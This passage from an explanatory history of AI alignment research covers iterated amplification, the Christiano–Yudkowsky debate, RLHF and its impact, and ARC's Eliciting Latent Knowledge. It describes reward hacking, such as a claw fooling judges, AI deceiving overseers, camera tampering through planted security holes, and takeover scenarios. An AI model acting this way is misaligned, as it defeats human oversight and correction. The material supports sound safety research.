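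Christiano planned to use oversight as well as imitation to keep the models aligned. Each new model should be stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the team that trains it, because the team consists of a person with many copies of that predecessor. The team can therefore examine the new model's work. Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the team would make them at random and penalise any sign of deception heavily. It would also train the model to ask when it is unsure what people would approve of. Christiano hoped this caution would be fairly easy to learn and would tend to reinforce itself, since a cautious assistant would try to find out where it is going wrong. He regarded this as a research plan with large open problems.

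In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues tried amplification in algorithmic environments, where problems divide neatly into smaller ones, and found that the system could efficiently learn complex behaviours. In their announcement for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said later versions were likely to include feedback from actual humans. The experiments showed that a network can learn from a training signal built from easier subproblems, but did not test whether people can break down questions about, say, economic policy in the same way, or whether the process preserves good intentions.

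### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought they might well not. His objections and Christiano's replies appear together in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), one of the few places where the two sides argue about a specific design.

Christiano had described an amplified system as something like a large number of people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, none of whom sees everything the group is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese questions. The room as a whole may understand Chinese although the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky argued that the bureaucracy might likewise understand and plan things that none of its members understand, in which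 case their good intentions wouldn't control what it does.

Yudkowsky's test case was an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks. The hypothetical workers start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how any number of them would invent such a method, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program. That program would then need to be aligned, and the workers could not tell whether it was.

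Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. But he argued that misalignment comes from specific processes inside the system that search for something other than what people want. He aimed to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Whether this can work depends on whether people can divide difficult thinking into small steps that are each safe and understandable. Christiano thought the two of them disagreed about that, and proposed finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed and running the experiments.

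Yudkowsky's other main objection was that nobody would get a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person. He said that a perfect imitation would be as trustworthy as the person, and he considered this a real advance over ordinary reinforcement learning. But an imitation that is only good enough to fool a human judge offers no protection against anything the judge can't detect. He gave the example of asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals.

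Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. Instead he needed a way for a stronger overseer to see why a weaker model had acted as it did, and a way to find or rule out the rare situations in which a model would behave terribly. If Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible, Christiano wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." His proposal therefore depends mostly on solving two problems that amplification does not solve by itself.

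Yudkowsky also argued that imitating people well enough is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference would take more skill than beating him. He thought an AI would already be dangerous by the time it could imitate people faithfully. Language models have since weakened this objection. Developers first train them to predict human writing, and the models could produce passable imitations of people well before they could outperform experts. But these are not the faithful copies his objection concerned, and he expected the guarantee to fail when an imitation was only passable.

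### Small deviations

In a later comment Yudkowsky made the point about training in general. Training a network on a loss produces a system that mostly fits the target but has "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but on which it behaves strangely, rather than one that simply minimises the loss. Image classifiers already had this problem, since a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture could make them mislabel it. Yudkowsky did not expect more computing power to remove these deviations. If each model in a series helps to train the next, any deviation in one may affect all the later ones.

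A simple calculation shows how quickly errors can build up. Suppose an amplified system combines 100 sub-answers, each wrong 1 percent of the time, and needs all of them to be right:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the system gets everything right only 37 percent of the time. Now suppose three copies answer each sub-question and the system takes the majority view. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong:

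3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 100 majority answers are right is about 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or 97 percent. Tripling the work has removed nearly all the risk.

This depends on the copies making their mistakes independently. If all three are the same network with the same blind spot, they fail together and the figure stays at 37 percent. If half of the errors have a shared cause and half are independent, voting raises it only to about 60 percent. On a question that each copy gets wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time, so voting makes things worse. The deviations Yudkowsky describes are likely to be shared, since they come from training and every copy has had the same training.

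Christiano had anticipated much of this. In October 2016 he proposed a more elaborate vote, in which three agents discuss a decision, each suggests an action, and all three say which suggestions they approve of. He noted two problems that don't arise when ordinary computers repeat a calculation to catch errors. First, there is often no single right answer. If an agent picks at random among 99 good actions and one bad one, and the good suggestions don't support each other, no vote can push the risk below 1 percent. Second, the agents have to be about equally capable, because one malicious superintelligence could talk two well-meaning humans into almost anything. He wrote that if this kind of error correction doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the approach.

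More recent work has the same limit. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a way to combine several models that stays safe as long as an adversary controls fewer than half of them. The speaker could not say how to get the good models in the first place.

Christiano's main answer to Yudkowsky was that not all deviations matter equally. If a model performs badly on unfamiliar inputs, developers can train it on those inputs. But they can't fix a failure that disables the means of correction, such as a model dismantling the system for retraining it. So he wanted a model that never fails in that way, even if it makes many ordinary mistakes. He thought this was a much easier target than an exact copy of human judgment, because the model could leave a very wide margin around anything irreversible.

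To get there, Christiano wanted the amplified team to keep searching for inputs on which the new model would behave badly. The searches could be unreliable without making the model equally unreliable. If one search in ten failed, a tenth of the tests would be wasted, but that would not mean the model was dangerous one time in ten. Wei Dai pointed out that a team that is good at this on average might still fail every time on the one model that matters. Christiano replied that about half of the team's training would consist of repeatedly testing the current model, so a team that kept failing at it could not be doing well on average. This answers Dai's objection only if the team can learn to test the current model, and Christiano said "we are just screwed anyway" if nobody can train a model to do that.

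The two also disagreed about the starting point. Yudkowsky thought that the first model in the series would already have to be very capable, and that ordinary training could not make such a capable model safe. He compared this to a person with an IQ of 100 trying to build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, which he thought they couldn't do even in a thousand years. Christiano replied that developers would never need to make such a jump, since their strongest aligned AI would always be close in capability to the one they were training. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody had explained how to get the first aligned AI.

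### An outside account of the disagreement

In 2017, after many conversations with both sides, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, tried to describe the dispute as a difference in intuitions. She began with what Christiano and MIRI agreed on. Christiano took the danger no less seriously than MIRI did, and both thought that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal and would tend to seek resources and deceive its operators. They also agreed that maximizing almost any simple objective would be bad for people, and that patching failures one at a time would not help.

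The two sides differed on how to resolve confusion. The intuition on MIRI's side, as Soares confirmed, was that something that looks messy often has a simple principle behind it, and that researchers who don't search for it only hide their confusion in a black box. For example, a neural network may learn to predict very well which mathematical statements are true without anyone learning how to reason under logical uncertainty. Once people have the principle, they can explain why an AI acts as it does, just as they can explain a chess program that looks ahead and assumes its opponent will play well. Without it, MIRI's side found it hard to imagine any good reason to believe an AI is aligned.

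Christiano's intuition came from technical research, where he had found that most problems either can be solved or can't be for a reason that people can identify. He therefore thought researchers should propose a solution, look for a fundamental obstruction, and repeat. He also suspected that good reasoning is as messy as biology. Programs built from written accounts of how people think had often done worse than systems that learned. Because safety researchers were a small minority of AI researchers, they were unlikely to invent a better kind of AI by themselves, so it made sense to find ways of aligning whatever the rest of the field produced.

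Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat compelling but was more optimistic about Christiano's approach than about the alternatives. She expected that if it failed, it would be because finding one good AI system is much easier than turning any unaligned system into a competitive aligned one. She noticed a hidden "universal quantifier" in the second task. Christiano had criticised MIRI for a claim about all possible solutions, but his own goal was a method that works for all the AI other people might build. He later limited this goal to some research programmes, which makes it less vulnerable to her point.

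In the discussion, a reader objected that "messy" versus "principled" was a false choice, because either way researchers would need a precise statement of what an aligned AI is and strong evidence that theirs is one. Taylor agreed, and guessed instead that the real disagreement was over whether people would make aligned versions of general AI algorithms such as deep learning or would have to invent algorithms of their own.

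Christiano explained why he hadn't joined MIRI's programme in an exchange with Yudkowsky that MIRI published. He agreed that agent foundations would help at least a little, but he thought that the hardest problems in his approach would also turn up in MIRI's, and that working on decision theory or logical uncertainty in the meantime was like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". Elsewhere he gave the example of logical inductors, which he said have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He thought MIRI's work would avoid these problems only if people gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which would severely handicap them against developers who didn't.

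MIRI's side did not quite accept that choice. By one account, Soares expected that an aligned AGI, if anyone managed to build one, would probably combine ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks with quite different parts. Christiano claimed that both programmes face the same problems. If nobody can avoid them, that is a reason to work on them directly, as he wanted to, but it doesn't show that trained networks are the best place to do it. His other evidence was his own experience of steady progress, which an outsider can't easily check. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and nobody had made them precise. He thought that even if iterated amplification was not the answer, it probably shared subproblems with whatever would matter later.

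Yudkowsky concluded that amplification was fundamentally not a way to get an aligned AGI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. The complaint about universal quantifiers does not apply here, because he was judging only one proposal. He added that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would align an AGI either, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

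### The essay ten years later

Christiano reread the essay in the summer of 2026, when he returned to ARC as executive director after a period as technical lead at the US government's AI safety institute. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) calls the essay "a good description of 2026". He expects the changes between today's systems and broadly superhuman ones to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

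The technical forecast has held up well. Today's leading systems are large neural networks with attention and various kinds of memory, trained partly by reinforcement learning. Christiano had put the chance at "more than 10 percent", so he can't claim to have predicted this, but he took it seriously when many in the field were working on something else. The essay's worry has held up too. Christiano now writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and that training them to avoid penalties may just make them better at not getting caught.

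He also still doubts that watching systems fail will show people how to fix them. His example is a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. He argues that going from that model to one that would try to take over the US government requires a change in scale but nothing conceptually surprising. If he is right, researchers have so far learned about as little about the central problem from the arrival of prosaic AGI as he expected in 2016.

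In a footnote, he makes his one substantial criticism of the essay, that it concentrated too much on developing new methods and too little on building scientific understanding. He attributes this largely to the essay's scope, but says he also underrated understanding at the time. In 2016 he had written as if a technique was the main thing researchers lacked. He now thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods, which he has chosen to work on himself.

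MIRI had also put understanding first, but it meant understanding ideal agents. *Returning to ARC* describes research aimed at understanding trained networks, specifically how misalignment arises during training and how developers could adjust the training to make it less likely.

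## The case for experiments on present systems

Christiano's essay was a theorist's argument for studying machine learning. Five months earlier, in June 2016, he had co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which called for experiments and presented five problems as "ready for experimentation today".

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine-learning system did not intend. It sorted them by what had gone wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

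| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | It earns reward for an office free of mess, so it disables its own vision and finds none |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | It has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking about each one |
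| Safe exploration | Trial and error includes errors that nobody can undo | It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It washes an office pet with soap, having never seen one before |

None of these problems requires a robot smarter than its owner, so researchers could look for them in systems they already had. The boat race that OpenAI described that December is an example of reward hacking.

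The discussion of side effects gives a fair idea of how the paper works. A designer who is worried about the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general idea is to penalise change itself:

reward = points for the task − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how much the office has changed and λ sets the penalty's size. But this robot would also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The result also depends on how the designer describes the office, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

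This pen-and-paper reasoning resembles the cauldron problem in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, but Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments. For distributional shift, they suggested training a leading speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then testing it on noisy and accented speech. Existing systems did badly on such speech and usually assigned high confidence to their wrong transcriptions. The challenge was to build a system that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Anyone with a new method could run the same test and compare results.

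### How far the paper argued against the theorists

Much of the public debate about AI accidents concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses MIRI only briefly. It says that MIRI had studied safety issues that might arise in very advanced AI, though "at a more philosophical level", and had not focused much on modern machine learning. It describes its own empirical approach as likely to be useful against many risks, both short-term and long-term.

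That is a claim about which research is most productive, and it does not imply that the problems MIRI studied were imaginary. In mid-2016 the two groups disagreed more about where to start than about what could go wrong. Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with earlier work on some of the same problems and thanked Jessica Taylor of MIRI for helpful discussions. They also cited Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit, the experiment from which Soares and Fallenstein had concluded that testing is not enough. They thought that case-by-case fixes would stop being adequate as systems became more autonomous, and they wanted a "unified approach".

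### Learning a goal from comparisons

A year later some of the same people tested a solution to part of the problem. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for scrambling an egg, but most people can recognise a well-scrambled one. Training a robot by reinforcement learning, however, can take thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch and score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict a person's judgments and do the scoring instead.

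Three things happen at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

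The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Let R be the total for the clip. The model's predicted chance that the person will prefer clip A to clip B is:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the model gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent, that the person picks A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training makes a bigger correction. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the chance that one beats the other.

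People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This matters when the model predicts a choice with near certainty. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and choosing it by accident produces a loss of 10. With the allowance for mistakes, the chance is about 5 percent and the loss about 3, so one mistaken answer affects the model less.

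They first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those of a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In one task people did better than the simulated judge, apparently because their instructions told them to favour a robot that was standing upright.

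Seven Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game, and the results varied widely:

- In Pong and BeamRider, agents with a simulated judge matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up.
- In Qbert, the agent with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
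- In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat a standard algorithm that had access to the score.

The method is most useful for tasks that have no ready-made reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip using about 900 comparisons. This took less than an hour of human time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

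The low cost may have been the most important result. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Human judgment had become cheap enough to use with the best reinforcement learning systems of the time, as Christiano's demand for competitive methods required. The performance figures are less reliable, because each result with human judges comes from a single run and the researchers themselves judged the backflips and two of the robotics tasks.

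### Fooling the judge and fooling the model

This project produced the robot claw that fooled human judges by only appearing to grasp a ball. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

A failure in Pong had a different cause. As a test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly, so the reward model learned only part of the goal. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They had exploited a gap in the reward model. They had not misled the judge, which was a program with access to the true score. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improved.

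These are good examples of what the empirical camp hoped for. Both failures appeared early and did no harm, and in Pong the researchers could run the method with and without the remedy and measure the difference. They also tested their way of choosing clips to show people, which favoured pairs where the predictions of several reward models differed. In some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

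The claw example is less reassuring about stronger systems. The researchers could add the white lines because they had noticed the trick. If an AI's trick fools the researchers as well as the judges, nobody will know to fix it. Christiano intended iterated amplification for that case.

### From backflips to chatbots

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explains why he worked on RLHF even though he expected it to fail eventually. Amplification and similar proposals also require a system to learn from expensive judgments, so somebody had to get the simple version working first. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even RLHF was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems. He also thought it unconvincing to argue that RLHF would not fix some speculative problem when nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem.

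Christiano had wanted to move to language models almost immediately. A prototype in mid-2017 used an older type of network and did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. A follow-up project trained models to summarise text, and by its end Christiano thought the method was ready for use in products.

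In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to general instructions. It started from GPT-3, which was trained to continue text and might respond to a question with more questions. First, people wrote good answers and the model learned to imitate them. Then people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings, as earlier work had done with comparisons of video clips. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

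Human feedback has since become one part of a larger process. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* describes using AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's work during RLHF. OpenAI also trains its models to reason about written policies, such as its Model Spec, a public description of how the models should behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human feedback. With methods like these, people still set the standard but judge fewer individual answers.

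### Anthropic's general case

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023), the fullest statement of the empirical position, argues that rapid progress in science and engineering is hard without "close contact with our object of study". In Anthropic's view, there are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone", and researchers who try may worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

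Anthropic gave an example of each mistake from the history of neural networks. Many researchers had believed on theoretical grounds that networks might fail to learn because training would get stuck in local minima, where no small change to the weights helps even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Researchers were also surprised to find that tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. These are fair examples of theory going wrong without data. But they concern theories of how networks learn, not MIRI's subject, and a MIRI researcher could take the second example as evidence that trained networks are hard to trust.

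Anthropic expected good experiments to make better theory possible, but it conceded much of what the theorists feared. Some problems might appear only when an AI is smart enough to deceive people. The most pessimistic scenarios might also look like the most optimistic ones until someone builds a very powerful system, in which case researchers would learn very little from years of reassuring experiments.

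Anthropic proposed two main ways to study dangers such as deception using present systems. The first was to deliberately train small models to be deceptive, while they are too weak to do harm, and measure how the tendency changes with size. The second was interpretability, which Anthropic called a "big, risky bet". If a model behaves well even in tests designed to tempt it, researchers cannot tell from its behaviour whether it is safe or only pretending to be, so they would have to look inside it. Anthropic also thought that failed experiments would be valuable if alignment proved impossible, since they could help persuade the world to stop developing dangerous AI. Christiano had made a similar argument for prosaic alignment in 2016.

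Anthropic argued that this research required some of the largest models in existence, because techniques such as Constitutional AI work only on large models and the most serious problems might arise only near human-level ability. A company that wanted to study the danger therefore also had to build the technology, and might speed up its development. Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it, then began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

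### Did human feedback speed up AI?

People had already argued about this trade-off in the case of RLHF, a safety technique that had helped produce ChatGPT. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Some people who worried about AI risk thought RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable and so hastened the danger it was meant to reduce.

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good dialogues, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

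The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first on examples that people rated highly and the second with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, though the two models may also have had different training data. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but this argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

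Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2–5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure and guessed that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic answered that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and might have three to five times the effect. Even that would raise Christiano's upper estimate only to a few months. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days. All of these figures are guesses, and neither side had data that could settle them.

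Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic replied that his work had then achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so his defence depends on alignment research gaining more from the head start than AI development did. He thought alignment research had gained more, because safety researchers were a small share of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He also thought that holding back a useful technique would only hide how capable the models were and lead to a more sudden jump later. He wrote that if learning from human judgments could never work, most of the benefits would disappear, which would be a strong argument against RLHF.

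Anthropic defended RLHF as real safety research because its later techniques depended on it. It even considered RLHF's commercial value an advantage, since that might encourage other developers to invest in making their models safer.

Christiano was less comfortable in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that getting an AI to do what people want is part of making the technology work, so better alignment also helps an authoritarian government that wants to rely on machines instead of people. He thought ChatGPT's acceleration of AI was probably bad on balance, though less so because it had prompted governments to prepare. He still believed that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. But he accepted that someone who thinks AI does more harm than good even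 without a takeover could easily conclude that the work is harmful on balance.

### Deployment as an experiment

By 2025 OpenAI had extended the empirical argument from laboratory experiments to public deployment. It said it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump and thought the only way to practise for it was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as it did when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It added that lessons from earlier models might not hold for later ones.

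Fortune (2025) reported in March that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in a statement that he thought favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, part of a series that speaks only for its individual authors, objects to the idea that the only real evidence comes from building the next system. It argues that scientists also use theories, supported by past observations, to predict the results of experiments, and that nobody has to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. It also quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that RLHF and its other current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people will be unable to supervise AI much smarter than they are.

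Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 against learning by trial and error where an error cannot be undone, such as a cleaning robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The same problem applies to developers who learn from their systems' failures. OpenAI's argument works while those failures remain small enough to recover from, and the company said that future models might need secure testing or restricted release instead.

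Amodei has since become more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he also wrote that studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a striking concession from the first author of *Concrete Problems*, but it fits Anthropic's view that the most serious problems might appear only in more capable systems. If he is right, researchers have only recently had models worth studying for alignment risks, and a slower pace would give them time to study them.

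## Worst-case theory for machine learning as a middle route

Christiano left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, as he explained in *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session. At ARC, his new organisation, he looked for a training method that would be safe whatever the network learned. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes his approach.

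The failure he wanted to rule out was an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction, which he called egregious misalignment. Most techniques for preventing it depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how networks will generalise and how they will change as they grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work however those facts came out, so he alternated between two activities:

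1. Propose a training method that handles every problem found so far.
2. Look for a failure story, a concrete and coherent account of how the method could produce an egregiously misaligned system or an uncompetitive one.

If he finds a story, he revises or discards the method. Otherwise, he makes the method more precise and looks again. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it must be consistent with what he knows about the world. If every method fails, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

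This is a much stricter standard than working in practice, but he thought it might be easier to use. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves. A method that has to work everywhere also has to work in toy cases, which are easy to reason about.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano said he was "flanked on two different sides". MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could align deep learning, while many researchers at AI companies thought existing techniques would probably be enough, or that only data would show what was hard. People on both sides expected him to keep working without making progress until he gave up. Like MIRI, he worked with pen and paper and gave little credit to a plan merely because it sounded reasonable, but he was studying trained networks and still wanted a competitive method. At best he hoped for convincing arguments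 rather than a proof of safety, and for some years in which people looked for a failure story and couldn't find one.

### Three methods and how they fail

Christiano's first example is human feedback. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for the plan whose video should score best.

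In the failure story, the predictive model predicts events better than the raters can. Some plans gain influence in ways the model can predict but people can't see. One such plan uses that influence to make the cameras show false footage. The footage can look better than any real future, so the search selects that plan. Christiano added detail to check that the story held together. For example, the AI might leave security holes in some configuration files and send an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He thought something like this was likely eventually but far from certain. Since he could find no contradiction in the story, he concluded that people would need help to judge the AI's plans.

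Iterated amplification gives people AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. The second story starts with a model that has learned physics from a great deal of video. Gradient descent searched through many possible models of the world and found a good one, which can also predict events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. That search was too big for an assistant to repeat and produced too many intermediate results for an assistant to memorise, so nobody can split it into pieces and delegate them. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind those who do, but those who use it may again choose a plan that depends on hidden tampering, because the assistants can't get at the off-screen information either. People therefore need access to what gradient descent found, as well as help with reasoning.

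Imitative generalisation tries to give them that access. Instead of searching through models that no person can follow, developers search for one that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. Roughly, the search looks for the highest value of:

score = log P(model) + log P(data | model)

The first term measures how plausible the model seems in advance, and the second measures how well it predicts the data. Suppose the best model describes the world as atoms and reads the video off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. The developers want the model to include an account of which atoms make up a person. If adding that account makes the model a million times less plausible in advance, the first term falls by about 13.8. The second doesn't rise, because the predictions were already as good as they could be. The search therefore leaves the account out, and the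 developers get a model that predicts the video but gives them no information about the people in it.

This story was inconsistent, since no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But Christiano could repair it by assuming only that the AI reasons at some level that is simpler than the human one, or just alien to it. He called the story exotic and said he had included it partly to show how far he would stretch the word "plausible".

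### A diamond in a vault

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* turned the difficulty behind these stories into a puzzle that other people could work on. In the puzzle, an AI runs a security system that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that should follow. The actions are too complicated for people to understand, so people judge them by the predicted footage. But some actions might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place.

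To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer hard ones truthfully.

Training could produce either of two reporters. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the footage and a the actions:

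direct translator: answer = T(z), the predictor's own information put into human terms
human simulator: answer = H(v, a), what a person would believe after seeing v and a

In every easy case the person is right, so T(z) = H(v, a) and both reporters match the label. They therefore have exactly the same loss, and gradient descent is guided only by the loss. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, in which case the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone and the simulator's is that it is safe.

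Human error makes the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, a perfect translator's answers will differ from 10 of the labels, while a perfect simulator's will match them all, so training favours the simulator.

### Why more data does not separate them

The natural remedy is to collect cases where the two reporters disagree. This requires someone who knows the truth when an observer would get it wrong. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong.

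But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants were honest and worked well. Even so, gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process of explaining things to people. To bring people's knowledge up to the predictor's level, developers might have to use far more computation than they used to train the predictor, and the method would no longer be competitive. If they use little enough computation to stay competitive, a simulator of the best-informed person fits all the labels.

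The last resort was imitative generalisation, which would give people the best predictive model itself. That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People could then predict the footage perfectly but be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

Since data alone did not settle it, Christiano and colleagues considered penalties on how a reporter works. A penalty on complexity would count against the simulator, which has to contain a whole human picture of the world. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor does, and the simulator doesn't, so the simulator could be the simpler of the two if the predictor is large enough.

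They also tried penalising reporters that wait for the later stages of the predictor's computation, because a translator can report a theft before the predictor has computed what the camera will show. The counterexample is a robber who disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is disabled, it is settled that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it, so a dishonest reporter can answer sooner than an honest one.

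These arguments show only that training could produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. For someone who wants a method that works in practice, that uncertainty is a reason to run the experiment, but under Christiano's rules the possibility of getting the simulator is enough to reject the method.

### The prize

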